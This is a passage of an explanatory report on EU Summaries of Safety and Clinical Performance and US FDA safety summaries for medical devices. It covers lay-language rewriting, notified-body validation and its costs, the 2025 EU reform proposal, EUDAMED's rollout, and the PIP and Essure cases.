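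The writer of a lay section can't assume that the reader knows medicine or has read about a clinical trial. The writer puts the everyday term first and the medical one in brackets, as in "blood clot (thrombus)". The manufacturer explains how it has controlled the risks, which ones remain, how likely they are and what to do if side effects appear. It also says how new the design is and whether the evidence comes from this device or an equivalent one. The Coordination Group warns against misleading patients about the strength of the evidence, "either by direct reporting or omission".

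Patients get less information than clinicians. Their version leaves out the list of standards, summarizes the studies briefly, and reduces the comparison with other treatments to a general description, with advice to talk to a professional. Most patients probably won't miss the standards, but the comparison is a greater loss because many of them are choosing between treatments.

An invented example shows what the rewording involves. A clinician's section on a pacemaker might contain this statement:

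> In a prospective follow-up study, lead dislodgement requiring surgical revision occurred in 12 of 400 patients (3.0%) within 12 months of implantation; a further 20 were lost to follow-up.

A lay version with the same numbers could read:

> The wire that joins the device to your heart can slip out of place (lead dislodgement). Some people then need another operation. In a study of 400 people, 12 needed one in the first year after getting the device. That is 3 in every 100 people. Another 20 people left the study before the year ended, so the true number may be higher.

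A company would be most tempted to cut the last sentence. Doing so would make the text shorter and friendlier but remove the only hint that 3 in 100 is uncertain. If all 20 missing patients had needed the operation, the figure would be 8 in 100.

### Testing whether patients understand it

The Coordination Group recommends a readability test, "for example by a test given to lay persons", and leaves the method to the manufacturer. Smirthwaite reports that some notified bodies may expect tests on real people. BSI accepts either people or software, provided that its reviewers are also satisfied that the text is simple and clear. One common software measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

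grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The clinical statement about the pacemaker lead scores about 19, well beyond a university degree. The lay version scores about 7, which corresponds to a reader of 12 or 13. The formula works well for these two versions, but a third version gets the best score, below 1, even though it leaves out the operation and every number: "In rare cases the wire may move. Your doctor can fix this."

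A software score can therefore show that a text is hard to read, but not that readers will learn what they need from it. Testing people with good questions can show whether they did. For example, someone who has read the lay version should be able to say roughly how many patients need a second operation. Smirthwaite recommends testing key messages this way, with actual patients where their condition might affect how well they understand the text. But because BSI accepts a score, a company that wants to save money has little reason to recruit anyone.

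The template itself would benefit from testing. The implant company Integrum has an SSCP page with a lay introduction, in English and German, that closely follows the Coordination Group's suggested wording. One sentence helpfully tells patients that a more extensive summary for healthcare professionals exists. The opening sentence is much weaker. It has about 30 words, including "the main aspects of the safety and clinical performance of the device", and scores about 17. It is a poor first sentence for a patient, though Integrum can hardly be blamed for using the official wording.

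### Translation

The manufacturer should translate the SSCP into the languages that each country where the device is sold accepts for instructions for use. Some countries accept English in instructions for professionals but not for patients, so the patient section may need translating into more languages than the rest. If none of these languages is English, the manufacturer should add an English version, though the Coordination Group's 2024 draft would make this optional.

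Since the notified body checks only one language version, the manufacturer is responsible for the accuracy of the translations. Each version should state which language the notified body validated. The Coordination Group doesn't ask for a new readability test after translation, so a company could test its English text on English speakers and then publish a Finnish translation that no lay person had read.

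### The complaint about copied text

In June 2026 BioMed Alliance, an association of 34 European medical societies, criticised the summaries as too hard to use. Its *Medical societies' position on the MDR/IVDR Revision Proposal* (2026) attributes this to a policy requiring manufacturers to "copy exact text from clinical evaluation reports", and argues that the result is of limited use to anyone unfamiliar with regulatory language. The association wants the summaries improved without reducing their number, and it opposes the Commission's proposal to drop the patient version.

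BioMed Alliance cites MDCG 2019-9 as the source of the policy, but the guidance contains no such rule. It requires the information to come from the full file and agree with it, so manufacturers can choose their own words. They have to do so in the lay section, because a clinical evaluation report is full of terms that the guidance tells them to explain. The clinicians' section should also be clear and suited to its readers. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-9* gives the same interpretation and warns companies against simply pasting in the report's executive summary.

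The complaint is more convincing as a description of what companies do. Smirthwaite tells manufacturers that the clinical section for professionals "could be largely copy-pasted" from the report's results and conclusions, depending on how they wrote the report. Copying is quick, and it is also safe because a reviewer at the notified body compares the SSCP with the report and might question any paraphrase. Smirthwaite also found that one of the most frequent errors in drafts was too much regulatory language, from teams used to writing for an assessor's checklist.

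Outsiders can't easily tell how much manufacturers copy from their clinical evaluation reports, because the reports are confidential. BioMed Alliance wants them made public, which would show how much is copied and give specialists the detail that a summary lacks. A simpler remedy would be for the Coordination Group to state plainly in Rev.2 that manufacturers may paraphrase, and for notified bodies to send back copied passages that a clinician would struggle to follow.

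## Having the EU summary checked by a notified body

Validation by the notified body is the only routine check in which someone outside the company reads the SSCP alongside the confidential evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to stop requiring this validation.

### What the reviewer compares

Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, a notified body has validated an SSCP once it is satisfied that the draft contains all the required elements, presents them accurately and agrees with the current versions of the relevant documents in the full file.

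Completeness is the simplest of these to check. To test agreement, a reviewer compares a statement in the draft with the document that supports it. If the draft gives a fracture rate of 0.3% after one year, the clinical evaluation report should give the same rate for the same period. The report's version also matters, because a company may have drafted its summary from January's report and then revised the report in March.

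Checking accuracy takes more judgement, since a statement can agree with the file and still mislead. Suppose a trial found that 90% of patients had less pain after three months but only 60% after two years. A reviewer who just matches figures would pass a draft that mentions only the 90%. One who also asks whether the draft presents the trial accurately should send it back, and can cite the manufacturer's duty to include unfavourable results. Notified bodies don't publish their comments on drafts, so outsiders can't tell which kind of reviewing is more common.

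When a certification route involves two notified bodies, the one that assesses the technical documentation validates the summary, which makes sense because its staff have read the evidence.

The same notified body usually certifies a device and validates its SSCP, but these are different judgements. To certify the device, it decides whether the evidence shows that the device is safe enough and works well enough to meet the legal requirements. To validate the SSCP, it decides whether the summary reports that evidence faithfully. For example, a notified body might certify an implant that fails in 8% of patients within five years, if those patients have no good alternative. The SSCP should pass validation if it gives the 8% figure, but not if it calls failures "rare". Patients can therefore treat validation as a sign that the summary is faithful to the evidence, but they can't use it to judge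 whether 8% is a good result.

The notified body also checks the summary against the full file without re-examining the file itself. If the clinical evaluation report omits a trial with unfavorable results, a summary that omits it too will agree with the file. The notified body should notice the missing trial when it assesses the device, but if it doesn't, validating the summary is unlikely to reveal the omission.

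### When the check takes place

The timing of the check depends on the device. Sutures, staples and similar class IIb implants get the same lighter treatment as class IIa implants, most of which are placed in the teeth.

| | Class III devices and most class IIb implants | Class IIa implants; sutures, staples and similar class IIb implants |
|---|---|---|
| First validation | Before the notified body issues the certificate | At least one summary per certificate beforehand; the others at some point while the certificate is valid |
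| Updates | Notified body checks changes against the latest safety report | The same, but it can wait if it has never validated the summary |
| Certificate renewal | Manufacturer submits a draft updated within the past 12 months, even if nothing is new | Manufacturer confirms that the summary still matches the file, or updates it |

The rules in the right-hand column allow companies to publish summaries before the notified body has checked them. A company that makes 20 kinds of dental filling could get its certificate after the notified body has validated one SSCP. The notified body would upload all 20 at that point and could take up to five years, the life of a certificate, to validate the other 19. The Medical Device Coordination Group wants the revision history in each document to state whether the notified body has validated that version, so readers who check it can find out.

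The notified body has less to read when it checks an update. The manufacturer sends the changed SSCP with its periodic safety update report, a regular account of experience with the device since it went on sale, and the notified body checks the summary against the report. Purely editorial changes don't need validation. During its regular surveillance, the notified body also has to check whether the manufacturer has failed to update its summary.

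### When the two sides disagree

The Coordination Group's guidance has no procedure for resolving disagreements between a manufacturer and a notified body over the text. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body can withhold the certificate until the text is fixed. A company that refuses to change a misleading sentence delays its own sales, so most of these disputes probably end in a rewrite. The notified body has less leverage when validation comes after the company has its certificate, because it would have to threaten to suspend it over the wording of a summary.

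The manufacturer can't easily switch to another notified body, either. Article 53 of the MDR forbids it to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application and tries another body, it has to declare the withdrawal.

The European Commission has proposed a formal process for certification disputes in general. A manufacturer or notified body could take an unresolved dispute to the national authority that supervises the notified body, and the authority would have to decide within 90 days. This would help a manufacturer whose reviewer was being unreasonable, but it wouldn't correct a reviewer who was too lenient, because neither party would have a reason to complain. Doctors and patients might object, but they couldn't use the process and can't see the file.

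### A checker paid by its client

Leniency is the more worrying possibility because the manufacturer pays for the check. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff document numbered SWD(2025) 1050 that accompanies the proposal, reports that a large manufacturer pays about €85,000 a year for surveillance audits, and that a review of a change to a device's technical documentation costs about €52,500 on average. The median fee for validating a new SSCP is €2,745. A notified body that lost a large client by insisting on an unwelcome paragraph would therefore lose far more than it had earned by checking the summary. Even an honest reviewer might give a good client the benefit of the doubt about whether "few patients" is a fair description.

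The usual example of failed checking is PIP's breast implants, which harmed thousands of women around the world, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). PIP's notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, had approved medical-grade silicone, but PIP used industrial silicone for several years. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a German patient's case, that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

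The PIP case shows how little the law demanded of notified bodies more clearly than it shows a problem with paid checkers. The company deceived its notified body, and it would probably also have deceived a government inspector who announced every visit and looked only at paperwork. Still, the fees may help explain why a notified body wouldn't do more than the law demanded, since surprise visits cost money and annoy clients.

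The case also shows that comparing a summary with approved documents can't reveal that the documents are false about the product. If the SSCP had existed at the time, PIP's draft and the approved documents would both have described medical-grade silicone, so a conscientious reviewer would have validated the summary. Detecting false documents takes surprise inspections, laboratory tests or surgeons reporting ruptured implants.

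The EU tightened the rules on designating and monitoring notified bodies in 2013, and again in the MDR. The main safeguards are now these:

- A notified body may not sell consultancy on devices to manufacturers, and its assessors' pay may not depend on the results of their assessments.
- It must make at least one unannounced audit of each manufacturer in every five-year certificate cycle.
- National authorities review samples of its work on technical and clinical documents. Experts from the Commission and other member states take part in designating it.
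- For certain high-risk devices, a panel of independent experts gives an opinion on its assessment of the clinical evidence.

These rules address much of what went wrong with PIP. The European Commission concludes that they have strengthened the system, but that notified bodies still differ in how they apply the law. The manufacturer also still chooses and pays the notified body. The safeguards mostly concern the device, and it isn't obvious which of them would catch a notified body that validated an overly favorable summary of a sound product. An outsider might, such as a surgeon who had worked on one of the trials and knew the results.

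A shortage of notified bodies has probably reduced the temptation to be lenient for now. There were very few when the MDR took effect, so manufacturers had to queue, and a notified body with a waiting list has little need to please its clients. Manufacturers have since complained of high costs, delays and unpredictable demands. This is some evidence against widespread leniency, though companies that received lenient reviews would be unlikely to complain about them. The temptation could grow as more notified bodies open and the rush to certify older devices ends.

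### What the check costs

The Commission didn't count SSCPs directly. It estimated the number from periodic safety update reports, assuming that manufacturers group their devices in the same way for both documents. This gave 7,252 summaries, of which 6,603 are for class III devices and class IIb implants and 649 are for class IIa implants. The European Commission's estimates of the cost per summary come from manufacturers, notified bodies and experts:

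| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First validation | €2,076 | €2,745 | €4,068 |
| Validation of an update | €1,697 | €2,407 | €3,624 |
| Drafting and translation | €42,000 | €56,000 | €70,000 |

At the median, first validation costs about 5% as much as drafting and translation (2,745 ÷ 56,000 = 4.9%). The percentage is this low because translation into Europe's many languages accounts for €50,000 of the €56,000. Drafting alone costs €6,000, and validation costs 46% as much as that, so for a document in one language the check would be a much larger share of the total cost.

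The check is still cheap in absolute terms. It costs €2,745, while the Commission assumes €75,000 for a device's first product certificate, about 27 times as much. If a reviewer's time costs €300 an hour, which is only a guess, €2,745 buys about nine hours. The reviewer can work this quickly only because the notified body is already studying the full file for the certificate, and someone starting from nothing would need far longer.

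Multiplying 7,252 summaries by €2,745 gives €19.9 million, but the Commission's total for first validation is €18.2 million, which corresponds to about 6,635 summaries. The Commission doesn't explain the difference. Counting all the summaries for higher-risk devices and about 5% of those for class IIa implants gives the lower number, so the Commission may have allowed for notified bodies checking only some of the class IIa summaries at first. Adding the similar summaries for blood and tissue tests brings the total to €20.7 million.

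Validating updates costs about another €20 million a year, assuming every summary changes once a year. That figure is probably too high, since manufacturers only need to change a summary if something in it has become incorrect or incomplete.

The Commission also estimates what manufacturers would save by dropping the lay section:

1,168 summaries × 20% of pages × €56,000 ≈ €13.1 million

The first number comes from assuming that about 16% of SSCPs have a section for patients. The Commission then assumes that this section takes up a fifth of the pages and that cost is proportional to length, which works out at €11,200 per summary.

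The 16% figure matters most and is hard to check, since the Commission attributes it only to industry and expert input. The figure seems low for a group of products that includes pacemakers, heart valves and breast implants, all of which need a lay section under the current guidance, but many implants are screws and plates, which don't need one. If half of all SSCPs had a lay section, the saving would be about €41 million, but far more patients would lose the lay section written for them.

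Together, the changes to the summaries, including those for blood and tissue tests, would save about €65 million at the median. Much of this saving is one-off, because a company drafts and first validates each summary only once. The Commission estimates that the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year, so the summaries account for very little of the total.

The Commission's estimate covers only validation fees and shorter documents, so it also omits the saving from class IIa implants, which would no longer need an SSCP. At €56,000 each, their 649 summaries come to about €36 million, which could be larger than either of the main savings for devices.

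A bigger gap is that the Commission didn't estimate what validation achieves, such as how many misleading statements it catches. It decided that the reform didn't need an impact assessment, reasoning that the changes were targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. For an implant that 10,000 people receive, the median fee comes to about 27 cents per patient, so the check wouldn't have to catch many misleading statements to be worth the money.

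### The proposal to end separate validation

The Commission published its proposal on 16 December 2025. The proposed Article 32 would change four things:

| | Article 32 now | Proposed Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | All class III and all implantable devices | Class III devices and class IIb implants, except well-established technologies |
| Readers | Intended users and, if relevant, patients | Intended users |
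| Notified body's task | Validate the draft | Receive the draft with the other documents |
| Publication | Notified body uploads the summary | Manufacturer ensures that it is in EUDAMED |

Custom-made and investigational devices would stay exempt. The proposal also keeps the phrase "any residual risks", so it wouldn't settle the argument about how many risks a summary has to list.

The article that sets the new scope also exempts well-established technologies, including those in class III. These are mature types of device that already get lighter treatment in parts of the MDR. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum describes the devices still covered as those whose technical documentation a notified body must assess, which a reader might take to mean every class III device and every class IIb implant.

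How many devices would no longer need an SSCP depends on the definition. The MDR currently lists particular products, such as sutures and staples. The Commission wants to replace the lists with a general definition based on existing guidance, and to reclassify well-established components of joint replacements. An ordinary artificial hip might then no longer need an SSCP. That would be reasonable for a design with decades of good results. But certain metal-on-metal hips were among the failures that led to the MDR, and hip replacement was already a mature field when companies introduced them. So it matters a great deal whether the definition covers a type of product or only a particular design with its own record.

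The European Commission argues that the summary does not need separate validation because the notified body already receives the draft. In the staff document, it adds that notified bodies would still review the summary as part of the technical documentation, either at first certification or, if they select that file, during surveillance.

This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's savings estimate, which counts the whole validation fee as saved. If a reviewer still spends a day comparing the summary with the file, the notified body will presumably charge for that day under another heading. So if the cost really disappears, most of the comparison probably does too. Some administrative work might end in either case, but it's unlikely to account for the full €20.7 million.

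The wording of the proposed article suggests that less checking would happen. The manufacturer must submit a draft, but the article does not require the notified body to compare it with anything or confirm that it is accurate. It also does not require the published summary to match the draft. A notified body might still read the summary carefully, but a manufacturer could reasonably object that the law does not require it to make the corrections the notified body requests.

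Other parts of the reform would remove later opportunities to check the summary. Certificates would no longer expire after five years by default, so no renewal would prompt a fresh look at it. Companies with a good record could have surveillance audits every two years instead of annually. Notified bodies would make unannounced audits only when they had a specific reason, and PIP's notified body had no such reason for years.

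In exchange, the Commission wants closer supervision of the notified bodies. A team including experts from the Commission and other member states would assess each body at least every two years, and these assessments would replace the full reassessment every five years. Manufacturers would still pay the notified bodies' fees, but the Commission could set the level and structure of those fees, which might reduce competition on price.

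**The lay section.** The Commission argues that the patient version should be dropped because summaries are expensive to write and keep up to date. It also points out that patients could still read the professional version, but that is little help to those who can't understand it.

The new wording would require the summary to be clear to the "intended user". For a class III device that patients operate themselves, that is the patient, so these patients may end up better off than the Commission intends. Patients with implants would lose the most, because the intended user of an implant is the surgeon.

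### Who supports the change

Manufacturers had asked for something like this when the Commission invited comments in September and October 2025. Some industry respondents complained that the summaries overlapped with other documents, and wanted less validation and translation. Notified bodies complained more narrowly that the rules on validating summaries contradicted the rules on checking only a sample of technical files. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions, and consumer organisations sent one, so it isn't surprising that costs came up more than readers' needs.

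BioMed Alliance opposes the cuts to the patient version and to the number of summaries, but its complaint about copied text makes validation harder to defend. Without a reviewer to satisfy, companies might write more plainly, though they could also leave things out more easily.

The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that it had set its position. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, responded that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, sell such checks, so it has an obvious interest and some relevant experience. The criticism suggests that the committee kept at least some of the Commission's cuts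 to checking, but it doesn't show what would happen to the SSCP. The vote doesn't commit the full Parliament, which in June was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027.

The member states hadn't agreed on a common position by June 2026 either. According to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), national delegations broadly welcomed the reform, but several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications, and some thought the new route for disputes would be difficult to operate as drafted. Most liked the idea of defining well-established technologies but wanted clearer criteria, and those criteria would affect how many devices keep their SSCP. The report doesn't mention the summaries. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, notified bodies must keep validating SSCPs under the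 current Article 32.

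## Publishing the summary and keeping it current

The FDA publishes an SSED once, when it rules on the device, and doesn't update it afterward. A European manufacturer has to keep its SSCP up to date, but for years the official database where it was supposed to appear wasn't ready. Readers who doubt either document can see only as much of the underlying evidence as confidentiality law allows.

### What the FDA keeps closed

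Before it approves a device, the FDA may not reveal that an application exists unless someone has already made that public. If a company has announced its PMA to investors, for example, the agency can acknowledge the application but must still keep the data confidential. Under one exception, in 21 CFR 814.9, the FDA may disclose a summary of part of the safety and effectiveness data when it is relevant to public consideration of a specific pending issue, most obviously at a public panel meeting.

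The FDA publishes the SSED with its order, so the public cannot comment on a draft. A surgeon who thinks the agency has misread a trial can say so only at the panel meeting, if there is one, or after the approval.

Once the FDA has approved or denied a PMA, the public can also ask for parts of the file:

- the protocols for tests and studies, unless the company shows that they are trade secrets
- reports of adverse reactions and complaints about the product, without patients' identities or trade secrets
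- the correspondence between the company and the FDA, and written summaries of their conversations
- any safety and effectiveness data that the company has already made public.

A researcher would probably most want the safety and effectiveness data that the company has not made public, but these generally stay confidential while the device remains approved. They become available, except for trade secrets, if the company abandons or withdraws its application, if the FDA denies or withdraws approval and the appeals are over, or if the FDA reclassifies the device.

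As a result, the public has a better claim to unpublished data on a device that failed than on one that surgeons regularly implant, probably because data on a successful product are worth more to competitors. Even for failed devices, access is limited in practice, because when a company quietly withdraws an application it never announced, outsiders don't know there is a file to request.

Three kinds of information remain confidential in almost all cases: manufacturing methods, including quality control; production and sales figures, except as totals that don't reveal confidential information; and quantitative formulas. FindLaw's *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file*, a 2025 copy of the rule, lists the same three.

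To keep trade secrets out of the SSED, the company must first mark what it considers secret in at least one copy of its application. The FDA reviewer then leaves that material out of the summary. When the FDA releases a document from the file with passages blacked out, readers can see where information was removed. An SSED doesn't mark its omissions, so readers can't tell whether a measurement is missing because it was a trade secret, because the reviewer thought it unimportant, or because nobody took it.

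### Confidentiality in Europe

Article 109 of the MDR is much less specific. It requires everyone involved in applying the law, including notified bodies and national authorities, to protect personal data, trade secrets and commercially confidential information. They must also not undermine enforcement, for instance by revealing details of an inspection. Trade secrets lose their protection where disclosure is in the public interest, but the article doesn't define the public interest or explain how a reader could invoke it. Member states also keep their own confidentiality rules, so one country's authority might release a document that another's would withhold.

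Europe therefore has no equivalent of the American list of which records become public and when. A doctor who wants the protocol of an American trial can cite a rule and request it from a government agency. In Europe, the manufacturer and a private certifier hold the full file, and the doctor would have to persuade one of them, or a national authority, that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interests. This makes the SSCP more important, because readers have fewer ways to obtain the documents behind it.

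Trade secrets are rarely a problem in the SSCP itself, because the manufacturer writes it and Article 32 doesn't require manufacturing methods or formulas. The article does require a summary of the clinical evaluation, so a company can't properly leave out a bad trial result by calling it confidential.

Europe is more open about failure in one respect. Mondaq's *New medical device and IVD registration and transparency requirements to apply* reports that, since 28 May 2026, notified bodies have had to record in EUDAMED the certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw as well as those they issue. It adds that the certificates database should eventually be open to everyone. A refused device still gets no published SSCP, but people should be able to find out about the refusal.

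### The long wait for EUDAMED

The EU had planned for EUDAMED to be ready before the MDR took effect. In 2019 the European Commission postponed it to 2022, and later moved the target for the full database to the second quarter of 2027. *EUDAMED Development Timeline Extended to Q2 2027*, a blog post on the Commission's plan, attributes the later delay to the project's complexity, the need for accurate and secure data, and the pandemic.

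When the MDR began to apply in May 2021, companies had to publish summaries but had no working system to publish them in. The European Commission's *MDCG endorsed documents and other guidance* lists the stopgaps that followed: guidance on "alternative technical solutions" in May 2021, a version for blood and tissue tests in 2022, and separate guidance in 2024 on publishing clinical investigation reports without the database. Many manufacturers put their SSCPs on their own websites, as the implant company Integrum did. A patient who knew the maker of an implant could find its SSCP with some searching, but a researcher who wanted every SSCP for hip implants had to go from company to company and couldn't tell how many were missing.

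In 2024 the EU changed the law so that parts of EUDAMED could become mandatory as they were finished. The Commission declared four parts functional on 27 November 2025, which made them mandatory six months later, on 28 May 2026. *EUDAMED mandatory use*, a page for clients of the notified body DNV, lists them as three registers, covering companies, devices, and notified bodies and their certificates, and a module that national authorities use to supervise the market. The module for reporting serious incidents was not included, and in March 2026 DNV expected it in the third quarter of that year.

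This order of work affects anyone who wants to compare a summary with later problems, because the summaries come early, with the certificates, and the incident reports that might contradict them come later.

According to *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, from the Irish regulator HPRA, manufacturers have until 28 November 2026 to register in EUDAMED devices that were already on the market. Notified bodies have until late May 2027 to enter older certificates for products that are still on sale. A device may therefore have an SSCP even if a search of EUDAMED in December 2026 doesn't find one.

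### Who uploads the summary

Under the 2022 guidance, only the notified body can upload an SSCP to EUDAMED. The main version should be a searchable PDF. The manufacturer has to give EUDAMED's address in the device's instructions for use. If the main version isn't in English, the manufacturer has 90 days to supply an English translation. It supplies other translations as it enters each market. Before selling the device in a country, it must check that EUDAMED contains the SSCP and any translation needed there.

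In June 2026 the MDCG announced that manufacturers would take over uploading both the main version and the translations. The notified body will tick a box to show which summary, or which parts of one, it has validated. The manufacturer is responsible for ensuring that the file it uploads is the one the notified body validated.

The change saves the notified body from handling translations it never checks, but the manufacturer now controls the file the public sees. A manufacturer could upload a validated SSCP and later replace it with a version that plays down a risk. If the tick stayed in place, readers would think the notified body had approved the new wording. MDCG leaves the details to its revision of the 2022 guidance, which may specify whether a new upload clears the tick.

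The legal basis is also weak. Article 32 still requires the notified body to upload the summary, as MDCG acknowledges before adding that "this policy is however evolving". MDCG's paper is non-binding and can't amend a regulation. The Commission's proposed reform would fix this, but until it passes, the software works in a way the law doesn't yet provide for.

The new upload function is also running late. MDCG originally planned to release it in a test version of EUDAMED in July 2026 and in the live database in October. The release notes for one 2026 test version, EUDAMED (2026), don't mention uploads by manufacturers. They announce that notified bodies can send certain certificates to the database automatically, but without the SSCP, which was left for "coming releases".

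In October, MDCG issued a revised paper moving that month's release to December, according to OpenRegulatory's *Management of SSCP in EUDAMED after mandatory use, explained*. The revision also changed the deadline for uploading the SSCPs of devices that were on the market before 28 May 2026. The June paper gave 27 February 2027, but the deadline is now 27 March 2027. If the function is released on 31 December, manufacturers will have 86 days to upload possibly several thousand summaries, most of them in several languages.

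Notified bodies have two months longer than that to enter the older certificates. They tick the box when they register or link a certificate, so some SSCPs that they validated years ago will probably appear in the database without a tick for a while. During those months, a missing tick doesn't necessarily mean that nobody checked the document.

Until the new function works, notified bodies upload only the main version of the SSCP, and only with new or updated certificates. Manufacturers handle the translations under the stopgap rules, so a Portuguese patient whose implant has its main SSCP in English may find it in EUDAMED but still have to ask the manufacturer for a Portuguese version.

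### A fixed summary and a revised one

An SSED describes the device and the evidence as of the day of the FDA's decision. This makes it a good historical record, since nobody can later rewrite its account of what the agency knew at approval. But a company can keep changing the device for decades through supplements to the original PMA, and the FDA writes a new SSED only for the few supplements that go through panel-track review.

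Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways, 1979–2012*, measured how much change this can involve. Their study, published in the medical journal JAMA, covers pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related devices that coordinate the heart's chambers. From 1979 to 2012, the FDA approved 77 original PMAs and 5,829 supplements for these devices, with a median of 50 supplements per PMA. Many supplements covered only manufacturing changes, but 37% changed the design, an average of about 28 per original PMA (5,829 × 0.37 ÷ 77). A typical PMA kept receiving supplements for 15 years.

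Most of these changes reached patients without a new trial. Rome and colleagues examined the 180-day supplements, a category for significant changes, that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012. Fifteen of the 64 (23%) included new clinical data.

This is often reasonable, because an engineer can test a longer-lasting battery properly on a bench, and a trial of every small improvement would keep better devices from patients for years. But bench tests sometimes miss problems. In 2004 the FDA used a supplement to approve Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a lead (the thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart). The SSED behind that approval described an older lead. The Sprint Fidelis fractured too often, and Medtronic withdrew it in 2007, after doctors had implanted it in more than 200,000 people.

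Heart devices are probably an extreme case, because their makers bring out new models so often. Still, anyone reading an SSED more than a few years old should check whether it describes the device now on sale. The FDA's PMA database lists each supplement with a short description, which usually shows that something changed but not how well the new version works.

In Europe, by contrast, the manufacturer must review the SSCP whenever it updates its periodic safety update report and its evaluation of clinical follow-up, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group. For class III devices and most implants, this happens at least once a year. For class IIa implants, the safety report is due at least every two years. If any clinical or safety information in the SSCP has become incorrect or incomplete, the manufacturer must revise it and bring every other section into line with the current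 file. If nothing has changed, the manufacturer can leave the text as it is, so an SSCP dated three years ago may still be current.

"At least once a year" can still mean a long wait. Suppose a new risk comes to light just after a company has finished its annual review. Under the 2022 guidance, the next steps could take this long:

| Step | Longest time the guidance allows |
|---|---|
| Next review of the SSCP | 365 days |
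| Validation by the notified body | No fixed limit; both sides should keep it short |
| Upload of the new main version | 15 days |
| Translation by the manufacturer | 90 days |
| Upload of the translation | 15 days |

That adds up to 485 days, or about 16 months, not counting the validation. For a class IIa implant, it would be 850 days, or about 28 months. A responsible company would act sooner, and urgent warnings go to doctors separately in field safety notices, but the SSCP is not a reliable source of news from the past month.

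Revision also has a drawback that the SSED avoids. Each new version of the SSCP replaces the old one in EUDAMED, and the guidance doesn't ask for earlier versions to stay public. The SSCP does keep the same reference number for life, and its revision history dates each version and describes the changes. The history is helpful if the company describes its changes candidly, but an entry that reads "clinical data updated" could mean that the company added a study or dropped an unfavorable one. Saving a copy of each version would let a researcher check what changed.

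### Essure from 2002 to 2018

The Essure sterilisation implant shows how outdated a safety summary can become when it isn't updated. A doctor placed a small metal coil in each fallopian tube through the vagina, without an incision. Over about three months, scar tissue grew into the coils and blocked the tubes. The FDA approved Essure in November 2002, when Conceptus made it. Bayer bought Conceptus in 2013.

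The 2002 SSED was based on two trials in which doctors tried to place the device in 745 women. In the main trial, the first procedure failed to place a coil in both tubes in about one woman in seven. None of the women who were able to rely on the device became pregnant. Known problems included coils that perforated the tube or came out. Most of the women were followed for only about a year, although the device was meant to stay in for life. Neither trial compared them with a group of women who had conventional surgery. As conditions of approval, the FDA required the company to follow the women for five years and to study how well newly trained doctors could place the coils.

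A careful reader in 2002 could therefore have seen that the long-term evidence was thin. The trials were also too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a serious harm affects one woman in 1,000, the chance that it affects none of 745 women is 0.999^745, or about 47%. The same harm would affect around 750 women if 750,000 had the device, and the companies eventually sold roughly that many Essure kits worldwide.

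The later evidence came out piece by piece, in many different places:

| Year | What happened | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The FDA let the company replace the contraindication for nickel allergy with a warning | Revised labelling |
| 2013 | The company added chronic pelvic pain and movement of the device to the listed risks | Revised labelling |
| 2015 | Five-year results from the main trial appeared, as did a large comparison with surgery | Medical journals |
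| 2015 | An FDA advisory panel heard from patients, doctors and the company | Records of the meeting |
| 2016 | The FDA ordered a new study and required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and a checklist for patients | FDA announcements and revised labelling |
| 2017 | An Irish notified body suspended the European certificate, and Bayer stopped selling Essure outside the United States | Regulators' notices and company statements |
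| 2018 | The FDA restricted sales to doctors who went through the checklist with patients, and Bayer ended US sales at the end of the year | FDA and company announcements |

The SSED didn't compare the device with surgery, the obvious alternative. *Safety and Efficacy of Hysteroscopic Sterilization Compared with Laparoscopic Sterilization* (Mao et al., 2015) used hospital records from New York State to compare 8,048 women who had the coil procedure with 44,278 who had keyhole surgery. The two groups had similar rates of unintended pregnancy in the first year, but the women with coils had about ten times the odds of needing another operation, or roughly two extra operations for every 100 women. The women weren't randomly assigned, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the groups, though a tenfold difference is hard to explain that way. The SSED's main claim, that the device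 prevented pregnancy, held up fairly well.

Patients' own reports were another source. By the end of 2017, MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, held nearly 27,000 reports about Essure. They are hard to interpret because many arrived after 2013, when patients had organised online and lawsuits had begun, and because one woman's problem could produce several reports. The reports were a good reason to investigate, but nobody could calculate a rate of adverse events from them.

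None of this changed the SSED. A woman who found it on the FDA's website in 2017 would have read the 2002 case for approval, with no mention of the boxed warning. The SSED was stricter on nickel allergy than the later labelling, so an outdated summary doesn't always understate the risks.

The end of sales didn't lead to a new summary either. The law requires one when the FDA withdraws an approval, but Bayer stopped selling Essure voluntarily, citing falling demand and maintaining that the device was safe. Ending sales also isn't one of the events that open a company's unpublished data to the public under 814.9. A company can therefore take a troubled device off the market without triggering the disclosures from which the public would learn the most about it.

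Essure never had an SSCP, because it left Europe before the MDR applied. If the rules had applied, the manufacturer would have had to add the pelvic pain, the movement of the coils and any safety notices at its yearly reviews, with frequencies where it had them. It should also have added the New York study once its literature search found it. A patient could then have read most of the information in the table above in one document, although in the company's words. It is less clear how long the updates would have continued, because the yearly cycle depends on a notified body that still certifies the device. Hundreds of thousands of women still had the coils in their bodies after Bayer stopped selling them.

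## Reading a summary critically, with a worked example

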